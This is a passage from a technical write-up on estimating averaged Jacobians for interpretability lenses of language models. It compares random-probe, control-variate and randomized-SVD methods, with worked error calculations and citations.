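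These speed-ups depend on how quickly the kernels' eigenvalues fall, and may not apply to a language model's averaged Jacobian. Where the J-lens vectors spread over most of the residual stream, as in the later layers of Sonnet 4.5, the spectrum may be much flatter, in which case plain probing would already be accurate.

### Squaring before or after averaging

The trace of the averaged Jacobian is the average of the traces for each prompt, so one can estimate it by drawing a new probe for each prompt. With 1,000 prompts, this gives 1,000 probes and takes one product per prompt. Hutch++ helps little here because it would need many products on every prompt.

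Averaging $\|J_c z\|^2$ over prompts overestimates the squared norm of the average Jacobian, because the Jacobians differ between prompts. In the first example, the Jacobians at (1, 1) and (−1, 1) have squared norms of 50 and 34, so the estimate converges to 42, but their average matrix has a squared norm of only 26. Using more prompts or probes does not correct this error. On Olmo 3, where one prompt's Jacobian differs from the average by roughly 57% of the average's norm, the estimate would be about a third too large.

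Ostrow and colleagues use an identity that suggests the remedy: the squared length of the average response to a direction equals the expected dot product of the responses in two independent contexts. One therefore splits the prompts into two disjoint halves, applies the same probe to both, averages the responses within each half, and takes the dot product of the two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[(J_A z)\cdot(J_B z)\big] = \|J_\ell\|_F^2.$$

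$J_A$ and $J_B$ are the average Jacobians over the two halves. In the example, suppose each half is one prompt, equally likely to have either Jacobian. The four combinations have expected dot products of 50, 10, 10 and 34, which average 26.

Averaging the responses over the whole corpus and then squaring is nearly as good, because it divides the excess by the number of prompts. For the Olmo figures, the squared norm would be 1.3% too large with 25 prompts. But using one probe for the whole corpus leaves a probe error of $\sqrt{2/r}$, or 45% at an effective rank of 10. Grouping 1,000 prompts into 500 pairs, each with its own probe, takes the same number of products and reduces the probe error to roughly 2%, although differences between prompts add some noise.

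Prompt noise also distorts the effective rank. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that noise spread evenly over all directions makes the participation ratio of averaged token representations too high. The noise varied in size by a factor of 700 across the networks it compared, so the distortion could have been mistaken for a real difference between them. Its correction likewise combines two disjoint halves of the contexts. If one averaged $J_c^\top J_c$ over prompts for a Jacobian with a true effective rank of 10, noise as large as Olmo's, spread evenly over 6,144 directions, would raise the estimate to about 18.

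Averaging the effective ranks of Jacobians from separate prompts can instead underestimate the effective rank of the average Jacobian. In the earlier example, the two Jacobians each have an effective rank of 1, but their average, the identity, has an effective rank of 2.

For some purposes, it is correct to square the Jacobian before averaging. *Q-WAM* (Akbari, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) compresses models that generate video and robot actions together, which requires knowing how much rounding errors in each layer disturb the final action. It averages $J^\top J$ over inputs because a disturbance does harm whichever way it pushes the action, so effects on different inputs should not cancel. Twelve Gaussian probes per input replace the 448 backward passes of an exact calculation, for a total of about 131,000 probes over 10,919 inputs. Even if a single direction dominated, the probe error in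 the trace would be about 0.4%. Predictions from the estimated matrices had a correlation of 0.95 with the damage from compressing each layer, compared with 0.04 for the size of the layer's own rounding error.

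## Random probes for the whole matrix

Hutchinson's estimator reduces each product $z^\top J$ to a single number. Keeping the whole product and multiplying it by $z$ again gives an estimate of every entry of the Jacobian:

$$\hat J = z\,(z^\top J), \qquad \mathbb{E}\,[\hat J] = \mathbb{E}\,[zz^\top]\,J = J.$$

The part in parentheses is one VJP, so each probe takes one backward pass. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over many probes. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the two sign probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) give

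$$\begin{pmatrix} 7 & 5 \\ 7 & 5 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -5 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which average to the right answer. Each estimate alone is poor. The squared errors of its entries add up to 50, which is also the squared norm of the matrix, so the relative error is 100%.

The general formula comes from writing out one entry. For a sign probe,

$$\hat J_{ij} = J_{ij} + \sum_{m \ne i} z_i z_m J_{mj}.$$

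Each unwanted term has mean zero, and no two of them are correlated, so the variance is the sum of $J_{mj}^2$ over the other rows $m$. *Posterior Flow Matching* (2026) uses the same argument for the diagonal of a Jacobian. Over the whole matrix, each squared entry contributes to the noise in the $d-1$ other entries of its column. The total is $(d-1)\|J\|_F^2$ for one probe, and averaging $K$ independent probes gives

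$$\text{relative Frobenius error} = \sqrt{\frac{d-1}{K}}.$$

For Gaussian probes, $d-1$ becomes $d+1$. At a hidden size of 6,144, the estimate from one sign probe has an error 78 times as large as the matrix, and averaging 6,144 probes still leaves an error of 100%. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 614,000 products on a single prompt, although 6,144 are enough to compute the matrix exactly.

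The exact algorithm is the same procedure with one-hot vectors (1 in one coordinate, 0 elsewhere) as probes. The matrices $zz^\top$ for the $d$ one-hot vectors sum to the identity. For independent random probes, the average of $zz^\top$ only approaches the identity as the number of probes grows, so a finite sample gives some directions too much weight and others too little.

### The forward gradient

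The one-row version of this estimator has a history of its own, as an alternative to backpropagation in training. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2022), in *Gradients without Backpropagation*, call it the forward gradient. A training loss $f$ has a single output, so its Jacobian is one row, the gradient. One draws a random direction $v$, computes the rate of change $\nabla f \cdot v$ with one JVP, and multiplies that number by $v$:

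$$g = (\nabla f \cdot v)\,v.$$

*Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) writes this as the gradient row times $vv^\top$, whose mean is the identity. For a gradient of (3, 4), the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) give (7, 7) and (−1, 1), the first columns of the two matrices above. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2024) points out that a nonzero forward gradient is less than 90° from the true gradient, so a small enough step against the forward gradient lowers the loss.

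Baydin and colleagues trained several small networks this way, in some cases up to twice as fast as with backpropagation. The method is harder to use on large networks because, according to *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation* (2025), a random direction gets closer to perpendicular to the true gradient as the number of weights $N$ grows, with a cosine of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. For a model with 355 million weights, the cosine is about 0.00005.

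Estimating a lens is easier because the relevant dimension is the hidden size, which is in the thousands, rather than the number of weights. JVPs can also estimate the lens, using $(Jv)\,v^\top$. The relative error for the whole matrix is the same, but each source layer needs new products.

### Perpendicular probes

Choosing the probes for one prompt to be perpendicular avoids covering the same direction twice. Take $k$ perpendicular probes of length $\sqrt{d}$ in random orientation, and let $P$ be the projection onto the subspace they span. Their average estimate is $(d/k)\,PJ$. The projection keeps a fraction $k/d$ of the squared norm on average, so the estimate has a mean squared norm of $(d/k)\|J\|_F^2$. Subtracting the squared norm of its mean leaves the squared error:

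$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat J - J\|_F^2 = \Big(\frac{d}{k} - 1\Big)\|J\|_F^2.$$

This error is zero at $k = d$, but it is little improvement when $k$ is small. With 32 probes at a hidden size of 3,584, the error is still 10.5 times the norm of the matrix. The noise comes from scaling by $d/k$, here 112, to compensate for the directions the probes missed.

Choosing probes more cleverly can't remove much of this noise if the estimate has to stay unbiased. *Unbiased Low-Rank Approximation for Repeated Matrix-Vector Multiplication* (Liu, 2026) gives an example in which random rank-one matrices replace the diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.4. A single random probe gives a mean squared error of 0.97. The best possible scheme returns diag(1.3, 0) with probability 9/13 and diag(0, 1.3) with probability 4/13, and its error is 0.72. *On Unbiased Low-Rank Approximation with Minimum Distortion* (Barnes,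 Cameron and Howard, 2025) gives an optimal scheme for any matrix, which samples its singular components. That requires knowing the matrix already, so for an unknown Jacobian the scheme's error serves only as a lower limit. Random perpendicular probes reach this limit when all the singular values are equal, but the limit is much lower when a few singular values dominate.

### A fixed budget of products

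The Jacobian estimate only needs to be reasonable after averaging over all the prompts, so a very noisy estimate for each prompt might be acceptable. With a budget of $B$ products, we have to choose between using many probes on each of a few prompts and using a few probes on each of many prompts.

Suppose each prompt gets $k$ perpendicular probes, drawn afresh, so the budget covers $B/k$ prompts. Let $J$ now be the averaged Jacobian, $J_c$ the Jacobian of one prompt, and $M$ the mean of $\|J_c\|_F^2$ over prompts. One prompt's estimate has a mean squared norm of $(d/k)M$ and a mean of $J$, so its variance is $(d/k)M - \|J\|_F^2$. Dividing by the number of prompts gives

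$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat J - J\|_F^2 = \frac{dM - k\|J\|_F^2}{B}.$$

The error falls as $k$ rises, so the best choice is $k = d$, the exact computation on fewer prompts. Let $s^2 = M - \|J\|_F^2$ be the prompt-to-prompt variance. The formula then separates into two parts:

$$\frac{d\,s^2}{B} + \frac{(d-k)\,\|J\|_F^2}{B}.$$

The first term is the squared error of an exact fit with the same budget, and the second is the additional squared error from probing. At worst, probing multiplies the squared error by $1 + \|J\|_F^2/s^2$.

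On Olmo 3, a single prompt's Jacobian differs from the average by roughly 57% of its norm, so $s^2$ is about a third of $\|J\|_F^2$ and the factor is about 4. Probing would therefore need almost four times as many products for the same accuracy. The table gives calculated errors for 32,000 products at a hidden size of 3,584, assuming the same prompt noise.

| Probes per prompt | Prompts | Relative error |
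|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 39% |
| 32 | 1,000 | 39% |
| 1,792 | 18 | 31% |
| 3,584 (exact) | 9 | 19% |

The penalty is smaller when the Jacobian varies more between prompts. In the laptop fit of deepseek-coder-1.3b in *jspace lenses*, the relative change in the running average was about 0.05 after 40 prompts. If the last prompt alone caused that change, a single prompt's Jacobian differed from the average by about 40 × 0.05 = 2 times the average's norm, and the penalty would be a factor of only about 1.2. This is a crude inference from one number.

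If the probes within a prompt are independent instead of perpendicular, the squared error is $\big((d-1)M + ks^2\big)/B$, which favors fewer probes per prompt, though only slightly when $k$ is small compared with $d$. *JLD* proves a result of the same form for the average of $J_c^\top J_c$, which its image-similarity measure uses. With $n$ inputs and $P$ independent probes on each, the squared error is

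$$\frac{V_{\text{content}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{probe}}}{nP},$$

where the two constants measure how much the inputs differ and how noisy a probe is.

The squared matrix $J^\top J$ is much easier to estimate than the Jacobian $J$. *JLD* used 400 random crops from 100 images, with eight Gaussian probes per crop. Two refits with new crops and probes differed from the original by 8.4%. With that model's 384 output coordinates, the same 3,200 products would leave an error of at least 35% in the averaged Jacobian. The estimate of $J^\top J$ uses $J^\top z$ twice, and that vector lies mostly along the dominant directions, so the estimate's error depends on the effective rank, which was about 40. The estimate of $J$ also includes the probe $z$, which can point in any direction in the output space.

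*RB-LDC* (Jeong, Jeon and Kim, 2026) uses the same squared estimate to decide which directions of an image generator's internal code most need protection from noise. It also proves that if the estimate is between $a$ and $b$ times the true matrix in every direction, the resulting design's risk is at most $b/a$ times the minimum.

### Subtracting what is already known

The price of probing is proportional to the squared norm of the matrix being probed, so it helps to probe a smaller matrix. A control variate is a known approximation $C$ that one subtracts before estimating and adds back afterwards. Each probe then estimates $J_c - C$, and the squared error becomes

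$$\frac{d\,s^2 + (d-k)\,\|J - C\|_F^2}{B}.$$

The simplest choice for $C$ is the identity, which takes no extra products because $z^\top(J_c - I)$ is $z^\top J_c - z^\top$. In the two-by-two example, subtracting the identity lowers the squared norm from 50 to 36, and the squared error of one sign probe falls by the same amount. Under the two earlier readings of the Olmo figures, the identity makes up between a quarter and a half of the squared norm. Subtracting it would reduce the factor of 4 to between 2.5 and 3.2.

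An earlier fit works much better. If $C$ is an exact fit on $m$ other prompts, its expected squared error is $s^2/m$, and the factor falls to at most $1 + 1/m$. With ten prompts, the factor is at most 1.1. But fitting those prompts takes $10d$ products, and using the same products to continue the exact fit would have reduced the error at least as much. A control variate therefore saves compute only when it comes from another source.

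One such source is a neighboring checkpoint of the same model. If the old checkpoint has a good lens, one can run the same probes on the same prompts through both models, estimate the difference between their Jacobians, and add it to the old lens. Much of the variation between prompts cancels because both models share it. Suppose the difference on a typical prompt has 20% of the norm of $J$. Each probe takes two products, one per model, so the added squared error is at most $0.08\,d\|J\|_F^2/B$, compared with about $0.33\,d\|J\|_F^2/B$ for a new exact fit with Olmo's prompt noise. The added error would be about a quarter as large, but this depends on the assumed 20%, and any error in the old lens carries over.

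Correcting an existing estimate with a few new products is an established idea in optimization. Baydin and colleagues cite Jacobian sketching, a 2018 method by Gower and others, and compare it to how quasi-Newton methods update their estimates of second derivatives.

Choosing probes that complement one another across prompts can also close the gap, without any earlier fit. This method divides a full set of $d$ perpendicular probes among the prompts, for example 32 to each. At a hidden size of 3,584, one set covers 112 prompts. The projections for those prompts add up to exactly the identity, so no direction is missed or counted twice, and the only remaining error comes from differences between prompts. The squared error is $d\,s^2/B$ for any number of probes per prompt, the same as for an exact fit.

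With one-hot probes, this means computing rows 1 to 32 on the first prompt, rows 33 to 64 on the second, and so on. The extra forward passes add about 3% to the arithmetic.

### Why readouts tolerate more noise

An error of 39% sounds ruinous, but a readout doesn't use the whole matrix at once. For an activation $h$ and a token with unembedding vector $u$, the estimated score before the final normalization is

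$$u^\top \hat J h = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (u \cdot z_i)(z_i \cdot Jh).$$

Each term multiplies two random numbers whose typical sizes are $\|u\|$ and $\|Jh\|$, the norms of the token vector and the response. Unless the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, the noise in the average is about

$$\frac{\|u\|\,\|Jh\|}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

Dividing the score by both norms gives the cosine between the token and the response, with noise of about $1/\sqrt{K}$. This noise does not depend on the hidden size, because one token's score includes the noise in only one output direction, whereas the Frobenius error adds up the noise in all $d$ directions.

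A ranked list compares many tokens, so some irrelevant ones will score highly by chance. If the noise is normally distributed, the largest chance score among $V$ tokens is about $\sqrt{2\ln V}$ standard deviations, or 4.9 for a vocabulary of 150,000. This formula slightly overstates the typical maximum. The figures below are calculations for sign probes on a fixed Jacobian with a hidden size of 3,584.

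| Products | Error of the whole matrix | Noise in one cosine | Largest chance cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 189% | 0.032 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 60% | 0.010 | 0.049 |
| 32,000 | 33% | 0.006 | 0.027 |

With 32,000 products, a token whose true cosine with the response is 0.1 would be easy to distinguish from the noise. With 1,000, about 120 irrelevant tokens would typically rank above it.

The final normalization doesn't change this ranking, but it flattens the probabilities because the noise lengthens the estimated response. With 1,000 products, the scores shrink to a little under half their correct size.

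When the probes differ between prompts, the noise depends on the size of the responses on individual prompts, not on the size of their average. This matters for directions whose effects vary with context, because their responses can mostly cancel in the average. If the responses along a direction are four times as large as their average, the largest chance cosine with 32,000 products rises from 0.027 to about 0.11.

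The errors are also fixed once the lens is fitted, so two similar activations will bring up the same spurious tokens, which could easily be mistaken for a consistent finding. Fitting two lenses with separate probes and trusting only the tokens that rank highly in both would remove most of the spurious ones.

Interventions are more sensitive to error in the estimated Jacobian because they use the J-lens vector $J^\top u$, which has $d$ coordinates. For a typical token, this vector's relative error is about as large as that of the whole matrix.

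### Two public lenses fitted with probes

The Hugging Face user Kameshr has released two lenses of this kind, also named *jspace lenses* but separate from the two earlier projects. One is for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers, hidden size 3,584) and the other is for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers, hidden size 4,096). Both used 1,000 prompts with 32 probes each. Kameshr calls the method a "fused Hutchinson VJP estimator", where "fused" probably means that one backward pass covers all the layers.

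Each model's fit therefore took 32,000 products, as many as an exact fit would use on nine prompts for Qwen or eight for Llama. If the code draws new probes for every prompt, the calculated probe error is at least 33% for Qwen and 36% for Llama, even if all prompts had the same Jacobian. With prompt noise like Olmo's, the total errors would be about 39% for Qwen and 41% for Llama, compared with about 19% and 21% for exact fits using the same number of products.

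The release doesn't specify whether the probes change from prompt to prompt, which greatly affects the error. If the same 32 probes served all 1,000 prompts, the estimate would be $\frac{1}{32}ZZ^\top$ times the averaged Jacobian, where the columns of $Z$ are the probes. For any activation, the response would lie in the 32-dimensional space the probes span. More prompts would not help, and the error would be about 11 times the norm of the true matrix. The noise in a single cosine would be 0.18, so the top tokens would be largely arbitrary.

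Anyone with the files can check whether the probes were reused by computing the rank of one stored matrix. If they were, the matrix would have rank at most 32, or, if the code subtracts the identity first, it would be the identity plus a matrix of rank at most 32.

The release also gives no comparison with an exact lens. The *jacobian-lens* collection could serve as a reference for any model that both cover. For Qwen, the calculations above predict that the released lens would have a cosine similarity of about 0.93 with a well-sampled exact lens if new probes were drawn for each prompt, and about 0.09 if the same probes were reused. A value well below 0.93 could also come from a difference in conventions, such as the choice of target layer.

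Whether nine exact prompts would have made a better lens depends on more than the Frobenius error. Nine short texts cover few topics, and a token closely tied to one of them could get a badly distorted score. Suppose a token's score for some activation, expressed as a cosine, varies between prompts with a standard deviation of $\tau$. Nine exact prompts leave an error of $\tau/3$. A thousand prompts with new probes leave an error of about $\tau/32$ from the choice of prompts and 0.0065 from the probes. The two methods are equally accurate when $\tau$ is about 0.02. If the differences between prompts were spread evenly over all output directions, $\tau$ would be about 0.01 and the exact fit would be more accurate, but $\tau$ could easily be larger for words that matter only in some contexts.

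The exact fit has more evidence behind it, since Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough to beat the older lenses on Sonnet 4.5. Complementary probes should combine the advantages of both. For the same 32,000 products, they leave an error of about $\tau/32$ from the choice of prompts and 0.0032 from the probes, so they match the exact fit when prompt noise is evenly spread and do better when it isn't. Switching to them would only require changing how the code chooses its 32 vectors for each prompt.

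## Low-rank approximation with randomized singular value decomposition

Random probes spread their effort evenly over all output directions. If a Jacobian stretches a few directions far more than the rest, it is more efficient to find those directions first and use the remaining products only on them. The singular value decomposition (SVD) identifies them by writing the matrix as a sum:

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

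Each term in the singular value decomposition maps an input direction $v_i$ to an output direction $u_i$, scaled by the singular value $\sigma_i$. The terms are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest. Keeping the first $k$ gives the best rank-$k$ approximation, and its squared Frobenius error is the sum of the remaining $\sigma_i^2$.

Standard SVD software needs the whole matrix. *Finding Structure with Randomness* (Halko, Martinsson and Tropp, 2011) explains how to get almost the same result from matrix-vector products alone.

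### Finding the directions, then measuring along them

To find $k$ directions, one uses $k + p$ random vectors, where $p$ is a small safety margin such as 10:

1. Make the random vectors the columns of a matrix $\Omega$ and compute $Y = J\Omega$, with one JVP per column.
2. Turn the columns of $Y$ into perpendicular vectors of unit length that span the same space. These form the matrix $Q$.
3. Compute $B = Q^\top J$, with one VJP per column of $Q$.
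4. Compute the SVD of $B$, which has only $k + p$ rows, and multiply its output directions by $Q$.

The approximation is $QB = QQ^\top J$. It works because a random input has a component along every $v_i$, and $J$ multiplies each component by its singular value. The outputs therefore lie mostly along the $u_i$ with the largest singular values.

Take the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) again, and suppose the only random vector is (1, 0). The JVP is (3, 4), so $Q$ is (0.6, 0.8). The VJP with $Q$ is (5, 4), which gives

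$$QB = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2.4 \\ 4 & 3.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The error is 42% of the matrix's norm, while the best approximation of rank one has an error of 32%.

The method takes $2(k+p)$ products per prompt, while the exact Jacobian takes $d$, the hidden size. The method therefore saves products only if $k + p < d/2$.

### A fast spectrum and a slow one

For $p \ge 2$, Halko, Martinsson and Tropp proved that

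$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J - QQ^\top J\|_F^2 \;\le\; \Big(1 + \frac{k}{p-1}\Big)\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2.$$

The sum is the squared error of the best rank-$k$ approximation, so the factor in front limits how much randomness can increase the error on average. The bound holds for every way of dividing the random vectors into $k$ and $p$, and the table uses the division that gives the tightest bound. The table compares two invented spectra at a hidden size of 6,144.

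| Singular values | Best error with 50 directions | Bound with 50 random vectors | Directions needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9^i$ (fast) | 0.5% | 3.0% | 22 |
| $1/\sqrt{i}$ (slow) | 72% | 92% | 5,600 |

With the fast-decaying spectrum, 100 products can replace the 6,144 needed for the exact computation. With the slow-decaying spectrum, reaching an error of 10% would take over 11,000 products, nearly twice as many as the exact computation.

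### Better directions from the same random vectors

Power iteration improves $Q$ by multiplying $Y$ by $JJ^\top$ before step 2. This cubes the weight of each singular value in $Y$, so directions with large singular values make up a larger share of it. In the example, the VJP of (3, 4) is (25, 20), and the JVP of that is (75, 200). Using this direction for $Q$ reduces the error from 42% to 31.8%, close to the optimum of 31.6%.

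Power iteration helps more in the worst case. With $k = 40$, $p = 10$ and a hidden size of 6,144, the expected largest singular value of the error is at most 153 times $\sigma_{41}$, the best possible value. One power iteration reduces this factor to 5.4, and two reduce it to 2.7. But power iteration can't lower the best possible error, so the slowly decaying spectrum would still leave an error of at least 72%.

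Rounding errors can make all the columns of $Y$ collapse toward the strongest direction, so implementations usually orthogonalize them after every multiplication. *Flat oceans* (2026), a study of invariance in trained networks, does this with two iterations when a layer's Jacobian is too large to store. It starts with 32 random vectors and doubles the number until a numerical check shows it has found the full rank. If it reaches the memory limit first, at 8,192 vectors for some layers, it reports only a lower bound on the rank.

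Block Krylov methods keep the earlier versions of $Y$ and build $Q$ from all of them. In the example, (3, 4) and (3, 8) span the whole plane, so the approximation becomes exact. These methods use the same number of products as power iteration, because the VJPs of the earlier blocks are already available, but the larger basis takes more memory.

The generalized Nyström method doesn't wait for $Q$. It chooses random vectors for both sides at the start, $\Omega$ for the JVPs and $\Psi$ for the VJPs, and combines the results:

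$$J \approx Y\,(\Psi^\top Y)^{+}\,W, \qquad Y = J\Omega, \quad W = \Psi^\top J.$$

The superscript plus denotes the pseudoinverse, which for a nonzero number is its reciprocal. With $\Omega = (1, 0)$ and $\Psi = (1, 1)$, the example gives an error of 43%, almost as low as the basic method's. With $\Psi = (1, -1)$, the error is 300%, because $\Psi^\top Y$ is only −1 and dividing by a small number magnifies the error. Using more vectors in $\Psi$ than in $\Omega$ remedies this. With about twice as many, the bound on the expected squared error is only double that of the basic method.

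### What averaging over prompts changes

All of these methods also work for a Jacobian averaged over prompts, provided that one averages the products before the next step. One multiplies each prompt's Jacobian by the same random vectors, averages the results, and computes $Q$ from that average. Averaging separate low-rank approximations of each prompt's Jacobian would instead lose whatever each approximation discarded, including weak effects that add up over many prompts.

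No one can compute $Q$ until the JVPs for the whole corpus are finished, so the VJPs need a second pass over the same text. With $s = k + p$ random vectors, the requirements for one source layer are:

| Method | JVPs per prompt | VJPs per prompt | Passes over the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic randomized SVD | $s$ | $s$ | 2 |
| One power iteration, or block Krylov | $2s$ | $2s$ | 4 |
| Generalized Nyström | $s$ | about $2s$ | 1 |
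| Exact | 0 | $d$ | 1 |

Generalized Nyström is convenient when several machines share the work. Both of its sketches are averages over prompts, so the machines only need to combine their results at the end.

Low-rank methods are less attractive when many layers are fitted, because one VJP covers every earlier layer but a JVP covers only its own source layer. It is therefore best to start with VJPs rather than JVPs, which gives a basis $Q$ of input directions and the approximation $JQQ^\top$. On Inkling, 50 random vectors would take 50 VJPs for all 65 source layers together, then 50 JVPs for each layer. This is as much arithmetic as about 1,700 products across the full depth, compared with about 3,300 when starting with JVPs and 6,144 for the exact fit. Even when starting with VJPs, the saving disappears at about 180 random vectors.

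The two passes should normally use the same prompts. If the first pass computes $Q$ from an average $J_A$ and the second measures a different average $J_B$, the error guarantee applies to $J_A$, but the result approximates $J_B$. This mismatch adds at most $\|J_A - J_B\|$ to the error. With the prompt noise measured on Olmo 3, the added error is up to 16% for two sets of 25 prompts and up to 2.6% for two sets of 1,000.

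A small mismatch can be worth accepting, because the first pass only has to find good directions. For example, using 100 prompts to find $Q$ and 1,000 to measure along it takes 45% fewer products than using 1,000 for both, and with Olmo's noise it adds at most 6% to the error. Generalized Nyström is more sensitive to a mismatch, since the pseudoinverse can magnify the difference.

### A few probes on each of many inputs

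Akbari and colleagues used a form of range finding to compress robot-control models. For each layer, they looked for the 32 input directions in which rounding errors do the most harm to the robot's action, so that they could keep those directions in 16-bit precision and round the rest to 4 bits. Their 12 probes per input are too few to find 32 directions in any one Jacobian, but the calculation amounts to range finding on a single tall matrix that stacks the Jacobians of all 10,919 inputs. That gives about 131,000 random vectors in total, for layers whose inputs have only about 1,000 coordinates.

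Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that the standard guarantee doesn't quite apply, because each probe touches only one block of the tall matrix. Their measurements suggest that the directions were good anyway. Taking medians over 12 layers, the chosen subspace contained 3.1% of the squared rounding error, no more than chance would predict, but that 3.1% caused 97% of the estimated damage to the action, compared with 2.9% for a random subspace of the same size.

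The same recipe would find the wrong directions for the Jacobian lens, because it estimates the average of $J^\top J$ instead of the averaged Jacobian. In the first two-by-two example, the second input, whose effect changes sign, contributes 17/42 of the trace of the average $J^\top J$ but only 1/26 of the squared norm of the averaged Jacobian. Finding the leading directions of the averaged Jacobian requires the same probes on every prompt, so that opposite effects can cancel before squaring.

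When the average of $J^\top J$ is the right target, one shared subspace can work well for individual inputs. *JLD* proves that, among subspaces of the same size, the one spanned by the leading directions of this average preserves the most sensitivity over all images. On its vision encoder, using these shared directions instead of directions fitted to each image lost a median of 5.0% of the sensitivity.

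### Are language-model Jacobians low-rank?

The J-lens vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 collapse into a small subspace in the early layers but span most of the residual stream after the first third. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they spread out further near the output, where the Jacobian approaches the identity. Within the middle layers, where the lens is most useful, they are most concentrated in the first half. Since every layer uses the same unembedding matrix, the early collapse must come from the Jacobian.

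In the four open models that Ostrow and colleagues studied, the leading singular values of the Jacobians fall off roughly as power laws. The three factors whose product gives a direction's response fall off much faster in Qwen3-14B, the largest model, than in the others. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that larger models may confine their consistent directions to a lower-rank subspace, which would make this method more useful as models grow. But a comparison of four models is weak evidence for this trend.

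There are two other reasons for caution. They kept only the top 100 singular values, out of between 2,304 and 5,120, because the rest might be noisy. The error of a low-rank approximation depends on the discarded values, and thousands of small ones can add up to more than a hundred large ones. Their Jacobians also cover only effects on later tokens, so they omit the direct path through the residual stream at the token's own position, which the standard lens includes.

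Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found even more concentrated spectra for single inputs, using a modified derivative called the detached Jacobian. Much of a transformer's nonlinearity comes from factors that multiply the signal: the scale used in normalization, the gates in the activation functions, and the attention weights. Golden computes these factors for a given input, then treats them as constants while differentiating. In models without bias terms, the output is then a sum of one matrix per input token times that token's embedding:

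$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+}\,x_i.$$

Here the superscript plus marks the detached Jacobian, not a pseudoinverse. The sum reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit precision. A later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports errors below 10⁻¹³ in double precision. Multiplying an ordinary Jacobian by the input generally doesn't give the output.

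The singular values of these matrices fall steeply, and the leading directions are often interpretable. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output directions decode to candidates such as "most" and "one", and the leading input directions decode to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin". In larger models, some output directions decode to words about the Golden Gate Bridge.

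Golden measures dimensionality by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. For the map from the embeddings to a given layer, the stable rank falls steadily with depth. But a low stable rank doesn't guarantee a good low-rank approximation. A matrix with one singular value of 100 and 4,000 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 1.4, yet its best rank-one approximation has an error of 53%. Golden's Jacobians are also for single inputs, and averaging over inputs can flatten even a steep spectrum.

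The clearest evidence against low rank comes from gpt2-medium. Depending on the layer, its averaged Jacobian needs 562 to 858 of its 1,024 dimensions to capture 90% of the sum of squared singular values, which still leaves a relative Frobenius error of 32%. Randomized SVD needs at least two products per dimension, so at every layer measured it would take more products than the 1,024 needed for the exact fit.

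In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) tested what the weaker directions contribute to a model's behavior. They computed the averaged Jacobian of Gemma-2-2B exactly, projected the model's activations onto the leading 1,536 of the Jacobian's 2,304 input directions, and ran the rest of the model. On a scale where 0% is the loss after erasing the activation and 100% is the loss of the unmodified model, the projection recovered 95% at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20. Erasing the whole activation increases the loss enormously, so a shortfall of 5% to 8% isn't negligible.

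On one classification benchmark, simple classifiers restricted to a few coordinates did better with the projected activations than with the originals, even when the projection kept only 768 directions. At that size, randomized SVD would need about two thirds as many products as the exact fit. A low-rank Jacobian may therefore be good enough for finding broad features of a text, even when it omits too much to reproduce the model's predictions.

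### Approximating the Jacobian minus the identity

The identity part of the Jacobian could explain why the evidence looks mixed. All singular values of the identity are 1, so no low-rank matrix approximates it well. If the learned part $R = J - I$ has rank $r$, then at least $d - 2r$ singular values of $J$ are exactly 1, because $J^\top J$ differs from the identity by a matrix of rank at most $2r$.

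Suppose $R$ has rank 10 and the same norm as the identity at a hidden size of 6,144. The best rank-10 approximation of $J$ then has an error of about 71%, and reducing the error to 10% takes about 6,000 directions. But the best rank-10 approximation of $R$ is exact. As with random probes, subtracting the identity takes no additional products, so one can apply randomized SVD to $R$ and then add the identity back.

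The measurements on gpt2-medium are compatible with a Jacobian $J$ that is the identity plus a low-rank matrix $R$. If $J$ were exactly the identity, capturing 90% of the squared singular values would take 922 dimensions. The strongest directions in gpt2-medium have about ten times the gain of the direct path. An identity matrix with between 6 and 36 such directions added would need roughly 860 to 560 dimensions, which almost exactly matches the measured range. A nearly full-rank $J$ is therefore not evidence against a low-rank $R$, although the match doesn't show that $R$ is low-rank, because many other spectra would give the same totals.

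*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) found a similar structure in a different Jacobian, that of a network's final weights with respect to its initial weights. Many of its singular values are close to 1, with nearly matching input and output directions, as one would expect if training preserved most changes to the initial weights.

The identity must matter much less in Claude's early layers. On its own, it would spread the J-lens vectors over as many dimensions as the unembedding matrix uses, so the learned part must be much stronger in those layers to make the vectors collapse into fewer dimensions. Subtracting the identity should therefore help most in the middle and late layers.

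There seems to be no published comparison of low-rank approximations of $J$ and $J - I$ for a language model. It would be easy to make one, since anyone can download an exact lens and compute both spectra without running the model. The correct multiple of the identity to subtract depends on how the lens combines positions. It is 1 if the lens sums over target positions, as the reference code does, and $2/(T+1)$, or about 0.016 for 128-token prompts, if the lens averages over all pairs of positions.

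### What truncation loses

The effect of truncation differs from token to token. Suppose a Jacobian with a hidden size of 6,144 has 100 singular values of 10, and all the others are 1. Keeping only the 100 strong directions gives these errors in the J-lens vectors:

| Share of the token's squared unembedding vector in the 100 strong output directions | Error of its J-lens vector |
|---|---|
| 20% | 20% |
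| 1.6% (random direction) | 61% |
| 0% | 100% |

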